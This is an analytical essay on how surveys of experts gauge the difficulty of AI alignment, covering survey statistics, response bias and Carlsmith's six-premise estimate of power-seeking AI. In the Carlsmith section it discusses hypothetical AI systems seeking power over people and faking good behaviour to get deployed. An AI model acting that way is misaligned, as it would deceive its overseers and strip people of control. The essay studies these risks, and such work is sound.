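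$$r_{\text{between}} = \frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta_1\,\Delta_2}{s_1 s_2}$$

to the overall correlation, where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the two scales. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, safety researchers averaged 1.57 out of 5 and academics 3.27, and the standard deviation was 1.19. Assume that safety researchers were also two points more familiar with instrumental convergence, on a scale with a standard deviation of 1.3. Then

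$$r_{\text{between}} = \frac{0.093 \times 0.907 \times (-1.7) \times 2}{1.19 \times 1.3} \approx -0.19$$

The two familiarity figures are guesses, but they show that the correlation could be close to zero among ordinary machine-learning researchers. Recalculating it for academics alone would settle whether it is.

Field ran one test of cause and effect, in which respondents read a randomly assigned passage, either one of three warnings about advanced technology or a news article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Their concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance. This is only weak evidence against the idea that knowledge raises concern, because five minutes of reading doesn't amount to knowing a field. The sample was also small. Only 87 people reached the part after the reading, or about 22 per passage, so a comparison of the final ratings would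 reliably detect only a difference of at least about one point on the five-point scale.

A better experiment would recruit several hundred machine-learning researchers with an invitation that doesn't mention risk. A random half would take a course lasting some weeks on alignment research, including the best objections to it, and the other half would take an equally long course on something else. The experimenters would test knowledge with a quiz, because people can overrate their own familiarity. They would ask the same questions about difficulty before the course, just after it and a year later. The two groups' answers should diverge if knowledge changes judgements. If instead concern leads people to learn about alignment, the answers should remain similar, and the people who were most worried at the start should be the ones who keep reading after the course.

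Following researchers for several years without assigning any courses would be cheaper. It would show whether concern or knowledge usually comes first, but a new job or a persuasive colleague could still cause both. Larger surveys that ask everyone only once can't separate these explanations. One such survey, ESPAI's from 2023, found the same pattern. People who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little, as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports.

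### The people who don't answer

Most invited experts never reply. Let $r$ be the share who do, $\bar{x}_R$ their average answer, and $\bar{x}_N$ the average that the others would have given. The error in the survey's average is

$$(1 - r)(\bar{x}_R - \bar{x}_N)$$

If respondents and non-respondents differ by one point on average, a response rate of 10% gives an error of 0.9 points, and a rate of 30% gives 0.7. Raising the response rate therefore helps only modestly, and the difference between the groups matters more. The reported rate also depends on who is counted. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, counting everyone who started the survey, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives 4% for the same survey, counting only the responses in the final analysis.

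One check is to compare respondents with non-respondents on public facts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) compares 406 respondents with 399 non-respondents and finds only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that respondents to a 2019 survey were cited less than non-respondents and were more likely to work in universities. Such comparisons can rule out a large bias from the characteristics they cover. But they don't cover opinions about AI risk, so the two groups can match on every characteristic compared and still disagree about how difficult the risks are to solve.

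A surveyor can also keep contacting a random sample of non-respondents until some of them answer. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), on a survey from the early 2010s, describes an attempt at this in which the researchers pressed 28 people by personal email and got three more replies, too few to support any conclusion. One of the original invitees had refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire", which shows that some people decline to take part because of their opinions. The method would work better with a budget for, say, ten-minute phone calls with 50 non-respondents.

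Drop-outs are easier to account for than non-respondents. About 95% of the people who answered at least one question in ESPAI's 2023 survey finished it. AI Impacts calculated that even if the missing 5% were the least worried people, the median estimate of extinction risk would still be 5%. The same calculation doesn't help with the 85% of invitees who never took part, because their answers could have moved the median almost anywhere.

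### Self-selection and reweighting

Self-selection is the most worrying form of non-response, since people take part because of the opinions the survey is meant to measure. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how large the effect might be. Before the event, at Harvard, audience members answered a question adapted from ESPAI about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% for AI researchers in the earlier survey. Self-selection explains only part of this gap, because the audience was not made up of AI researchers, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years between the surveys.

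The simplest precaution is to send an invitation that doesn't reveal the topic. ESPAI's invitation used the phrase "the future of AI progress". Surveys can also ask how much respondents had previously thought about the subject, then check the answers of those who had hardly done so, since strong feelings are unlikely to have drawn them in. In ESPAI, this group's median was also 5%, so worried people's eagerness to take part cannot explain that figure. The check provides less evidence about sceptics who stayed away.

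If a survey has too many members of one group, the surveyor can correct the mix by reweighting. Suppose that 60 alignment researchers and 40 machine-learning authors estimate the chance that a safety project will miss its target by 2031:

| Estimated chance of failure | Alignment researchers | Machine-learning authors | Everyone | Share after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 16 | 22 | 37% |
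| 40% | 12 | 12 | 24 | 29% |
| 60% | 18 | 8 | 26 | 21% |
| 80% | 24 | 4 | 28 | 13% |

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order. Among the 100 respondents it is 60%, since only 46 people gave a lower figure. But if alignment researchers make up 10% of the population that the survey is meant to represent, each of their answers gets a weight of 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17, and each machine-learning author's answer gets a weight of 0.90/0.40, or 2.25. Answers of 40% or less then carry 66% of the total weight, so the median drops to 40% even though everyone's answer is the same as before.

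Reweighting corrects only the mix of groups. If the 40 machine-learning authors were unusually worried, reweighting gives their answers even more influence. It also assumes that groups should be weighted by headcount, which is doubtful when the smaller group knows more about the project. The surveyor should therefore publish each group's median (here 60% and 40%) next to any combined figure.

### Who gains from the answer

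Researchers may benefit from calling their field's problem hard, because a hard problem justifies grants and jobs, while a company may benefit from calling the same problem manageable, because that reassures customers and makes strict regulation less likely. These incentives can bias even honest experts, because people more often hear arguments that suit their employer and have less reason to look for flaws in them.

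One way to check whether employment affects experts' views is to compare people who do similar work for different employers. In ESPAI's 2023 survey, the median extinction risk was 5% both in universities and in industry, which counts against a large effect of employment on that question. However, many people in industry have no stake in the leading AI companies, and the question was about how likely extinction is, not how hard the risks are to solve. O'Donovan and colleagues did find that researchers in firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, as we would expect if employment affected their views. But such comparisons can't show whether a job changed people's views or attracted people who already held them. Surveying the same people before and after they change employer would help separate the two explanations.

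Statements against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that in the summer of 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI development might outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Commercial self-interest does not easily explain the letter, although the signers were self-selected and may not be typical of their colleagues.

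The people who run surveys also have interests. AE Studio pursues what it calls neglected approaches to alignment, and Berg and colleagues took their respondents' pessimism as support for them. The Future of Life Institute, which funded and partnered in the national security survey, hosts a public call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. O'Donovan and colleagues present their 3% as a corrective to the focus on speculative risks. AI Impacts works on existential risk and denies that its funders influence ESPAI, arguing that money for such surveys is easy to find and that much of it goes to respondents. These interests don't prove that the results are wrong. Readers can check for a sponsor's influence by comparing the published summary with the questions and raw answers. Surveyors can make this check unnecessary by having someone with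 the opposite interest help write the questions.

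## Asking for ratings, and what the surveys found

Three surveys have asked experts something close to "how hard is this to solve?", each with a different measure. AI Impacts asked published machine-learning researchers to compare one safety problem with other problems in AI. O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked specialists what $10 million would achieve. Saeri and colleagues asked their Delphi panel how likely a catastrophe was with and without countermeasures.

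### Harder than other problems in AI

AI Impacts has run ESPAI four times, with 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. For the 2022 survey it sampled people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and in 2023 it added four more venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two, so the wider sample probably didn't change the results much. Almost all of the 2023 questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

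One group of questions begins with a summary of an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A machine pursues the objective people give it, and has no reason to protect anything they care about that the objective leaves out. For example, a system told only to shorten a hospital's waiting list might discharge patients who are still ill. The summary includes the line "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". AI Impacts then asked whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is "to work on this problem today, compared to other problems in AI", and "How hard do you think this problem is compared to other problems in AI?"

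In 2023, 36% of respondents said the problem was harder than others in AI and 21% said it was much harder, so the median answer was "harder". A small majority considered the problem very important (41%) or among the most important in the field (13%). But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. These views can be consistent if respondents expected the work to go better once more advanced systems exist. The answers in 2022 followed the same pattern. Compared with 2016, respondents saw the problem as more important, more urgent and harder.

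These figures support the claim that most AI researchers who answered think this problem is harder than the usual problem in their field. The survey asked them to compare it with "other problems in AI", which a respondent might take to mean getting a robot to fold laundry or a program to prove new theorems. AI Impacts did not ask the same question about any near-term harm, so the figures don't show whether researchers think loss of control is harder to prevent than fraud or discrimination, and the 57% is not evidence of a horizon effect.

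The vague comparison also makes the trend since 2016 hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher thought in 2016 that Russell's problem and a typical AI problem would each take 1,000 researcher-years. By 2023 large language models had made many tasks easier, and the researcher now thinks a typical problem would take 200. Their answer should move from "as hard" to "harder", or even "much harder", although their estimate for Russell's problem hasn't changed. The ratings can also fall, as researchers solve the easier problems and only hard ones remain for comparison. Nobody can tell from the ratings how much of the change came from new opinions about Russell's problem.

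The ratings are also hard to interpret because respondents who don't think the summary describes a real problem still have to say how hard it is. Some may choose "much easier" because they see nothing to solve, and others may imagine that the problem is real and choose "harder". Surveyors could avoid this by adding an option for people who reject the premise, or by reporting the difficulty ratings separately for those who accept it.

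AI Impacts was more careful about wording when it asked about the chance of extinction or something similarly bad. It used four versions of that question, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes no alternative versions of the difficulty question. AI Impacts could have asked a random half of respondents to compare Russell's problem with making hiring software fair, for example, and the other half to compare it with making AI systems better at mathematics. If the two halves gave very different answers, the rating would depend mostly on the comparison.

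One question in the 2023 survey avoids some of these faults. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that users of typical leading AI systems in 2028 would know the true reasons for a system's choices, meaning that the system correctly explains its internal decision-making in a way people can understand. Among respondents, 26% said this was very unlikely (below 10%), 35% said unlikely (10% to 40%), and only one in five said likely or very likely. The question defines the systems, the target and the date, so people can check the answers in 2028. But it doesn't specify how much work developers would put in, so a pessimistic answer could mean either that the problem is hard or that few people will work on it.

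AI Impacts also asked about 2043. The median respondent gave roughly even odds that at least some leading systems could by then be trusted to explain their actions accurately. The later date allows fifteen more years of work, and "at least some" systems is an easier target than "typical" ones. Either difference could raise the odds without any horizon effect.

### The 2024 wave

AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth wave in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026), AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies. The response rate was 10%, down from 15% in 2023. After removing people it had invited by mistake, AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably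 underrepresented, because those companies have been publishing less and less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people.

Portfolio reports figures on timing, extinction, worries and research priorities, but no answers to the questions about Russell's argument. The other figures can't replace those answers. For instance, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024 on the most general version of the question, but this doesn't necessarily mean that researchers now think the problem is harder. Respondents also expected advanced AI sooner, with even odds of machines outdoing humans at every task by 2042 instead of 2047, so they may have thought there was less time to solve an equally hard problem. Who responded may also have changed.

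The share of respondents who supported more safety research rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. These answers also don't measure how difficult respondents think the problem is, since someone may want more research because the problem is hard, because it is solvable, or because so few people have been working on it.

### What $10 million would buy

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to tell funders where a modest sum would do the most good. They divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas, leaving out law and policy. For each area they knew, the specialists rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

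The statement about importance was that solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI (more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage). The statement about tractability was that the extra $10 million over two years would bring "significant, measurable advancements". O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25, which they called the area's promise.

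They invited 515 researchers, chiefly the lead authors of important papers in each area, between December 2024 and February 2025. The 53 who took part completed 546 assessments, or about five per area. These five areas scored highest, with the number of ratings in brackets:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting how abilities emerge as AI models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
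| Testing models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing models for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

With so few ratings, the order means little. The three people who rated the importance of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear testing must have given two fives and a four. If one of the fives had been a four, the average would have fallen to 4.33 and the promise score to 18.78, moving the area from second place to below the other four. Only the monitoring of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) received as many as nine ratings. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional, and they left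 out areas with two ratings or fewer.

Six of the ten highest-scoring areas are about better tests for dangerous capabilities. This pattern is better evidence than the order of the areas. Different people rated different areas, so one unusual expert couldn't have produced it alone. The wording may have raised the scores for tests, however, because a new test is itself a measurement and its developers can easily show "measurable" progress within two years. The ratings suggest that testing is a good use of $10 million, but not that the dangers being tested for are easy to remove, since finding out that a model can help someone build a weapon doesn't stop the model from doing so.

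The eight areas that scored high on importance but low on tractability fall into two groups. One is security engineering, which includes access control, supply chains, protecting the keys that guard a model's parameters, and "confidential" computing hardware that protects data even while processing it. The other concerns what happens inside a model and includes eliciting latent knowledge, the attempt to extract information a model contains even when its ordinary answers don't reveal it.

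A low tractability rating probably means different things for the two groups, though an expert would disagree with the statement about $10 million in both cases. O'Brien and colleagues describe the security work as dependent on infrastructure and on cooperation between disciplines, and recommend larger coordinated programmes over two to five years. Engineers may know roughly what to build but need far more than $10 million to build it. For latent knowledge, the obstacle may be that nobody has a reliable method, and ten times the money might not produce one. This is the kind of difficulty Cotton-Barratt discusses, where even the order of magnitude of the effort is unknown.

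Using a fixed sum also favours small fields. Another $10 million would increase spending sixfold in a field that would otherwise spend $2 million over two years, but by only 1% in a field that would otherwise spend $1 billion. Small fields would not have this advantage if the question were about doubling the effort. The fixed sum makes sense for a funder with $10 million to give away, but not for someone comparing how hard the problems are.

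The two-year window also counts against slow work, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. A project might need six years and have a 50% chance of solving an important problem, but show little progress until the end. Even an expert who thinks it an excellent investment should disagree that the next two years would bring significant, measurable progress, and should disagree again if asked two years later. If funders followed the ratings each time, the project would never start.

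The ratings do not divide neatly between long-term and near-term risks. The window would make long-term risks seem harder if slow work were mostly about them, but testing for deception and scheming, which mainly concerns long-term risks, was rated just as tractable as testing for cyberattacks. Access control, a familiar problem for any company with secrets, was among the areas rated not tractable. The survey is a poor guide to near-term harm because the threshold of 100 deaths or $10 billion leaves out most individual cases of fraud or discrimination, and the list contains no laws or policies.

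Of the 53 specialists, 52 rated at least one area 4 or more on both questions, which O'Brien and colleagues take as a strong signal for funders. The signal would be stronger if the specialists had been judging other people's fields. Most of the invitations went to people who had written important papers in the listed areas, so many respondents were in effect saying whether their own line of research deserved another $10 million.

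Such a survey would be much more informative about difficulty if the surveyors asked experts to rate each area's tractability with $10 million over two years, $100 million over two years, and $100 million over six years. If the rating rises with the money, progress in the area is expensive. If it rises only with the longer period, progress is slow. If it stays low throughout, the expert probably doubts that anybody knows what to do. Asking for three ratings would triple the number of tractability questions, so the surveyors would have to shorten the list of 105 areas, but each remaining area would get more ratings.

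### Risk with and without countermeasures

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study in late 2025. In the scenario without further measures against AI risks, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks a chance of catastrophe above 10%. In the scenario with pragmatic countermeasures, only five risks remained above 10%: dangerous capabilities; weapons and cyberattacks; environmental harm; inequality and unemployment; and the centralisation of power in a few people or organisations. All 24 remained above 5%.

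Power centralisation makes a useful comparison with dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics:

| Risk | No further measures | Pragmatic countermeasures | Fall in percentage points | Residual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 9.5 | 0.56 |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 9.6 | 0.42 |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% | 7 | 0.61 |

Power centralisation looks the hardest of the three risks on either measure, because the panel expected the countermeasures to reduce it by the fewest points and the smallest share. Points are the better measure for a government that wants to prevent as much expected harm as possible, while the share is better for judging how hard a risk is to reduce.

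Only the larger differences between the ratios deserve attention. Because the figures for the second scenario are rounded to whole percentages, the ratio for dangerous capabilities could be as high as 0.58 and the one for power centralisation as low as 0.57, so rounding alone makes their order uncertain. The experts also disagreed considerably. In the first scenario, the 95% confidence interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics. These intervals can't be converted directly into intervals for the ratios, because the same people answered under both scenarios, and someone who gives high figures in one will tend to give high figures in the other. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so a reader with some statistical training could work out the uncertainty in the ratios.

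Saeri and colleagues caution that high figures have more room to fall, which matters when drops are measured in points. If countermeasures halved every risk, a risk of 20% would fall by 10 points and a risk of 6% by only 3, although neither was easier to reduce. Large falls among the worst risks therefore don't show that those risks are the most tractable. Saeri and colleagues did not measure tractability or specify the amount of extra effort, so their figures don't show what an extra dollar or year would achieve.

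The ratio removes the headroom effect only if low estimates can shrink as easily as high ones, and they may not. An expert with no idea what to expect might split the 100 points equally among the five levels of harm in both scenarios, giving 20 to catastrophe each time. If a quarter of the raters did this, they would add five points to the average for every risk in both scenarios. Without those five points, the ratio would be 7/16.5, or about 0.42, for dangerous capabilities and 2/11.6, or about 0.17, for competitive dynamics. A small risk that appeared to fall from 8% to 6% would have a ratio of 0.33 instead of 0.75.

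The figure of a quarter is invented, and the experts may have been much more careful. But any group of raters who give the same answer regardless of the scenario will make every risk seem harder to solve than it is, especially small risks. Such answers might also help explain why all 24 risks stayed above 5%. This should be easy to check in the published data by counting how many people gave equal or identical answers.

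Competitive dynamics has the lowest ratio of the three, which seems odd. Races between companies or states are notoriously hard to stop, since each side fears that the other will continue. The ratio may be low because experts were asked, in the second scenario, to assume that organisations and governments make pragmatic efforts to reduce the risks. For most risks this leaves a technical or practical problem to solve, but in a race, getting the competitors to make such efforts is most of the problem, so the scenario assumes away much of the difficulty. An expert could reasonably think that these efforts would make a race far less dangerous, and also that the competitors won't make them.

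The same issue affects the other risks to a smaller degree. The panel held the developers of general-purpose AI and those who govern it most responsible for addressing the risks, but judged users and the public most vulnerable. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines responsibility by whether an actor should lead the effort, whether it has the skills and resources, and how much it contributes to the harm. When the people who could reduce a risk are not the ones who suffer from it, they may do too little even if good countermeasures exist. The residual ratio leaves this out, but surveyors could account for it by also asking how likely organisations and governments are to adopt the countermeasures.

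The risks are also harder to rank because some of the categories overlap. An AI system that helps terrorists make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so reducing one risk would also reduce the other. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, notes that the figures for different risks should not be combined into a total for this reason. The effort needed for each risk can't be added up either, because some of the work would count towards several risks.

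An earlier survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk et al., 2024), asked experts about 27 specific countermeasures. When a survey names the measure, such as an independent audit before a model's release, everyone is at least judging the same kind of action, and a low rating counts against that action without implying that the whole risk is hopeless. But judgements about single measures don't add up to a judgement of the risk, because two audits may catch the same faults, and a weak measure may become useful only in combination with another. A combined design could describe a specific package of, say, five measures and then ask for the probabilities with and without it.

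### Familiar harms and novel ones

In the Delphi study, the novel risks were not consistently the stubborn ones, as we might expect them to be if time horizon or unfamiliarity made problems look harder. The five risks the panel left above 10% include dangerous capabilities, a fairly new concern, but also inequality and unemployment, which are among the oldest worries about any technology, and environmental harm.

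Part of the reason may be the definition of catastrophe. The financial threshold of $100 billion is about a thousandth of annual world economic output, so a wave of unemployment could pass it without a single death. Other risks would have to cause something much more severe to count, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues warn that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind was easiest to quantify. If experts on unemployment were thinking of money and experts on dangerous capabilities were thinking of deaths, the two figures of more than 10% describe different events.

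Respondents to AI Impacts tended to worry more about familiar harms. In the 2023 survey, they rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. 86% said that the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% said the same about the manipulation of public opinion. Portfolio reports 2024 figures of 83% and 77% for these scenarios, but only 46% and 43% for two scenarios about powerful AI systems with the wrong goals.

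Yet most respondents in 2023 called Russell's problem, which is about such systems, harder than other problems in AI. The same population of researchers can evidently consider a problem unusually hard and still worry more about something else. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* notes that a scenario might seem concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that the answers don't show which. The answers also don't show which scenario respondents thought would be easiest to prevent. Stopping deepfakes altogether might be impossible even if every AI system did exactly what its developers wanted.

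Misalignment is not among the five risks that stayed above 10% in the Delphi panel's estimates, so its estimated chance of causing a catastrophe with countermeasures was at most 10%. That is below the figure for environmental harm, but it doesn't show that experts find misalignment easier to deal with, because the panel was judging only the years up to 2030. An expert who thinks that misaligned AI systems would be almost impossible to control, but that nobody will build systems capable of a catastrophe before 2035, should give a very low figure both with and without countermeasures. An expert who expects such systems in 2027 and thinks the problem is easy to solve should give a high figure without countermeasures and a low one with them. Their figures with countermeasures could be identical, even though they have nearly opposite opinions about how difficult the problem is.

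## Breaking a long-term problem into steps

The Delphi panel's figure for misalignment combined beliefs about how soon dangerous AI systems will exist and how hard they will be to control. Surveyors can separate these beliefs by splitting the outcome into steps and asking about each one, which forecasters call decomposition. This also gives experts a way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. As with the steps towards a solution, the forecaster multiplies the probabilities of the steps. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened, however unlikely the expert thinks they are.

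### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used this method to estimate the chance that humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070. He worked at Open Philanthropy, which funds research on AI risk. His argument concerns what he calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as science, engineering or persuasion), make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

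The forecasting firm Good Judgment later asked a group of superforecasters, generalists whose forecasts in earlier tournaments were unusually accurate, to estimate the probability of the same premises. Carlsmith published their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
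|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| 3. Building APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
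| 6. This outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | about 5% | 1% |

Carlsmith's overall figure is the product of his six answers:

$$0.65 \times 0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.40 \times 0.95 \approx 0.05$$

He thought the true figure might be a point or two higher, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the six premises were false. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell whether he had come to think alignment was harder or had changed his mind about something else, such as when APS systems will arrive.

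The third premise is a direct judgement of difficulty, but only a relative one. The 40% is Carlsmith's probability that one task is much harder than another. It doesn't measure how many years or researchers the harder task needs.

Carlsmith expected it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances, because developers choose systems by their measurable behaviour and neither control nor fully understand their objectives. But the premise only requires the system to behave well in the circumstances it actually meets, and developers can restrict both those circumstances and the system's abilities. Carlsmith also thought that selecting strongly against visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would expose many problems. Some systems might fake good behaviour, but only if they had a reason to care about being deployed,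 and developers would be watching for it.

Timing still influences the answer. Carlsmith remarked that 50 years is a long time to make progress, but the premise doesn't specify when APS systems arrive. An expert who expects them in 2030 is judging what researchers can do in a few years, rather than the decades they would have if the systems arrived in 2065.

Difficulty also has a limited effect on the overall estimate. Someone who was certain of the third premise but accepted Carlsmith's other five figures would get only 13%.

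### How far the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers to comment on a draft and give their own probabilities. Carlsmith collected their comments in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) and added some later ones. Ten reviewers gave a figure for the third premise as he had worded it:

| Reviewer | Third premise | Overall risk by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
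| Anonymous | 80% | 2% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 75% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 75% | 30% |
| Neel Nanda | 70% | 9% |
| Ben Levinstein | 65% | 12% |
| Christian Tarsney | 50% | 3.5% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 40% | 0.5% |
| David Wallace | 30% | 2% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 15% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.00002% |

The median for the third premise is 57.5%, almost the same as the superforecasters' 58%. An eleventh reviewer, Nate Soares, gave 95% for a similar premise that did not assume strong incentives to build the systems.

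People who agree about difficulty can disagree widely about the overall risk. The anonymous reviewer and Kokotajlo gave nearly the same answer on the third premise, but Kokotajlo's overall figure is more than 30 times as high. The anonymous reviewer expected smaller failures to alert people in time, and so gave only a 10% chance of damage above $1 trillion. Aschenbrenner matched Carlsmith's 40% on difficulty, but his estimate of the overall risk was a tenth of Carlsmith's. An expert's estimated chance of catastrophe is therefore often a poor measure of how hard they think alignment is.

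Thorstad's 0.1% reflects doubt about whether there is much of a problem to solve. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for worry needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals tend to share sub-goals, and that none of the leading defences establishes it. If AI systems have no general tendency to seek power, developers need little skill to prevent it. Averaging his answer with Kokotajlo's would combine a view about whether the problem exists with a view about how hard it is. The same can happen with answers to ESPAI's question about Russell's argument.

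The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the technical problem but more optimistic about what would follow. An automatically generated summary beneath his post wrongly says they thought alignment was less difficult than he did, a mistake readers might also make from their overall figure of 1%.

The product of their six medians is about 0.2%, not 1%. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the product of a group's medians can differ from the median of its members' overall estimates, but the fivefold gap shows that the method of combining the answers matters. In a separate question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200, assuming that AGI exists by 2070. The later date, the assumption about AGI and the broader event could all have raised that number.

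Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, their accuracy on such distant questions was less proven, and he already knew that many thoughtful people worried less than he did. He also thought that the sixth premise was largely a matter of ethics, on which good forecasters have no special authority. But he accepted that their lower numbers should make him less confident, since higher ones would have made him more confident.

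### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group known for its pessimism about alignment, objected to the method. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argued that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give middling probabilities at each step, which pushes the result towards $1/2^n$ for $n$ steps. That is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the format.

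Soares's colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had already named this the multiple-stage fallacy. Besides middling probabilities, he warned of two other faults: forgetting that an outcome can come about by a route that skips some of the steps, and failing to update enough on the earlier steps. The last is the least obvious. Suppose that a disaster happens only if a developer's tests, a regulator and an international agreement all fail. The world is equally likely to turn out careful, in which case each safeguard has a 10% chance of failing, or careless, in which case each has a 90% chance. Seen from today, each safeguard has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying these gives 12.5%. But if the tests fail, the world is probably a careless one, so the regulator's chance of failing rises to 82%. If the regulator fails too, the chance for the agreement rises to 89%. The correct answer is

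$$0.50 \times 0.82 \times 0.89 \approx 36.5\%$$

or almost three times as much.

One of Yudkowsky's examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that freezing a body will allow its later revival. Kaufman defended the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). He had used conditional probabilities, and he saw no likely alternative routes to revival. Businesses use the same method to estimate how many website visitors will buy something, and he thought it worked much better than guessing the total. Kaufman conceded that it is hard to fully imagine what one would believe after the earlier steps had come true, and he considered this a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

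Carlsmith replied to Soares that some outcomes do require many things to go wrong, and that a single question about the outcome can hide this. He also reworked his argument into three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check because he made the new numbers consistent with the old ones, as he more or less admitted. Soares got 77% with three premises and 69% with six. Doubling the number of steps therefore lowered his estimate by 8 percentage points, which is far too little to explain the gap between 77% and 5%, so most of their disagreement was about AI risk itself.

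The format can also push estimates of risk up. Soares pointed out that one could describe survival as requiring several things to go right, such as enough time, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would then leave only a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive without all three. The forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes a related point about lists of alternative routes. Ten independent routes to disaster, each with a modest-looking 10% chance, give a 65% chance that at least one happens.

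Surveyors could detect some of this bias by asking for the overall probability directly as well as for the probability of each step. Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters whether the product of their answers differed from the figure they would otherwise have given, and in which direction. Surveyors could also split the group at random and give one half three steps and the other six, or ask one half about catastrophe and the other about survival.

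Someone who only wants to know about difficulty can read the third premise on its own. This avoids the effect of multiplying probabilities, but not the tendency to give middling answers. Carlsmith's 40%, the reviewers' median of 57.5% and the superforecasters' 58% are all close to 50%, which is also the answer people give when they have no idea.

### Arguments without numbers

Most writing about the difficulty of alignment contains no probabilities, but readers can still ask which step the author is discussing, what kind of system they have in mind, and what observation would count against the claim. If no observation would, people surveying expert opinion can't check the claim and shouldn't give it much weight.

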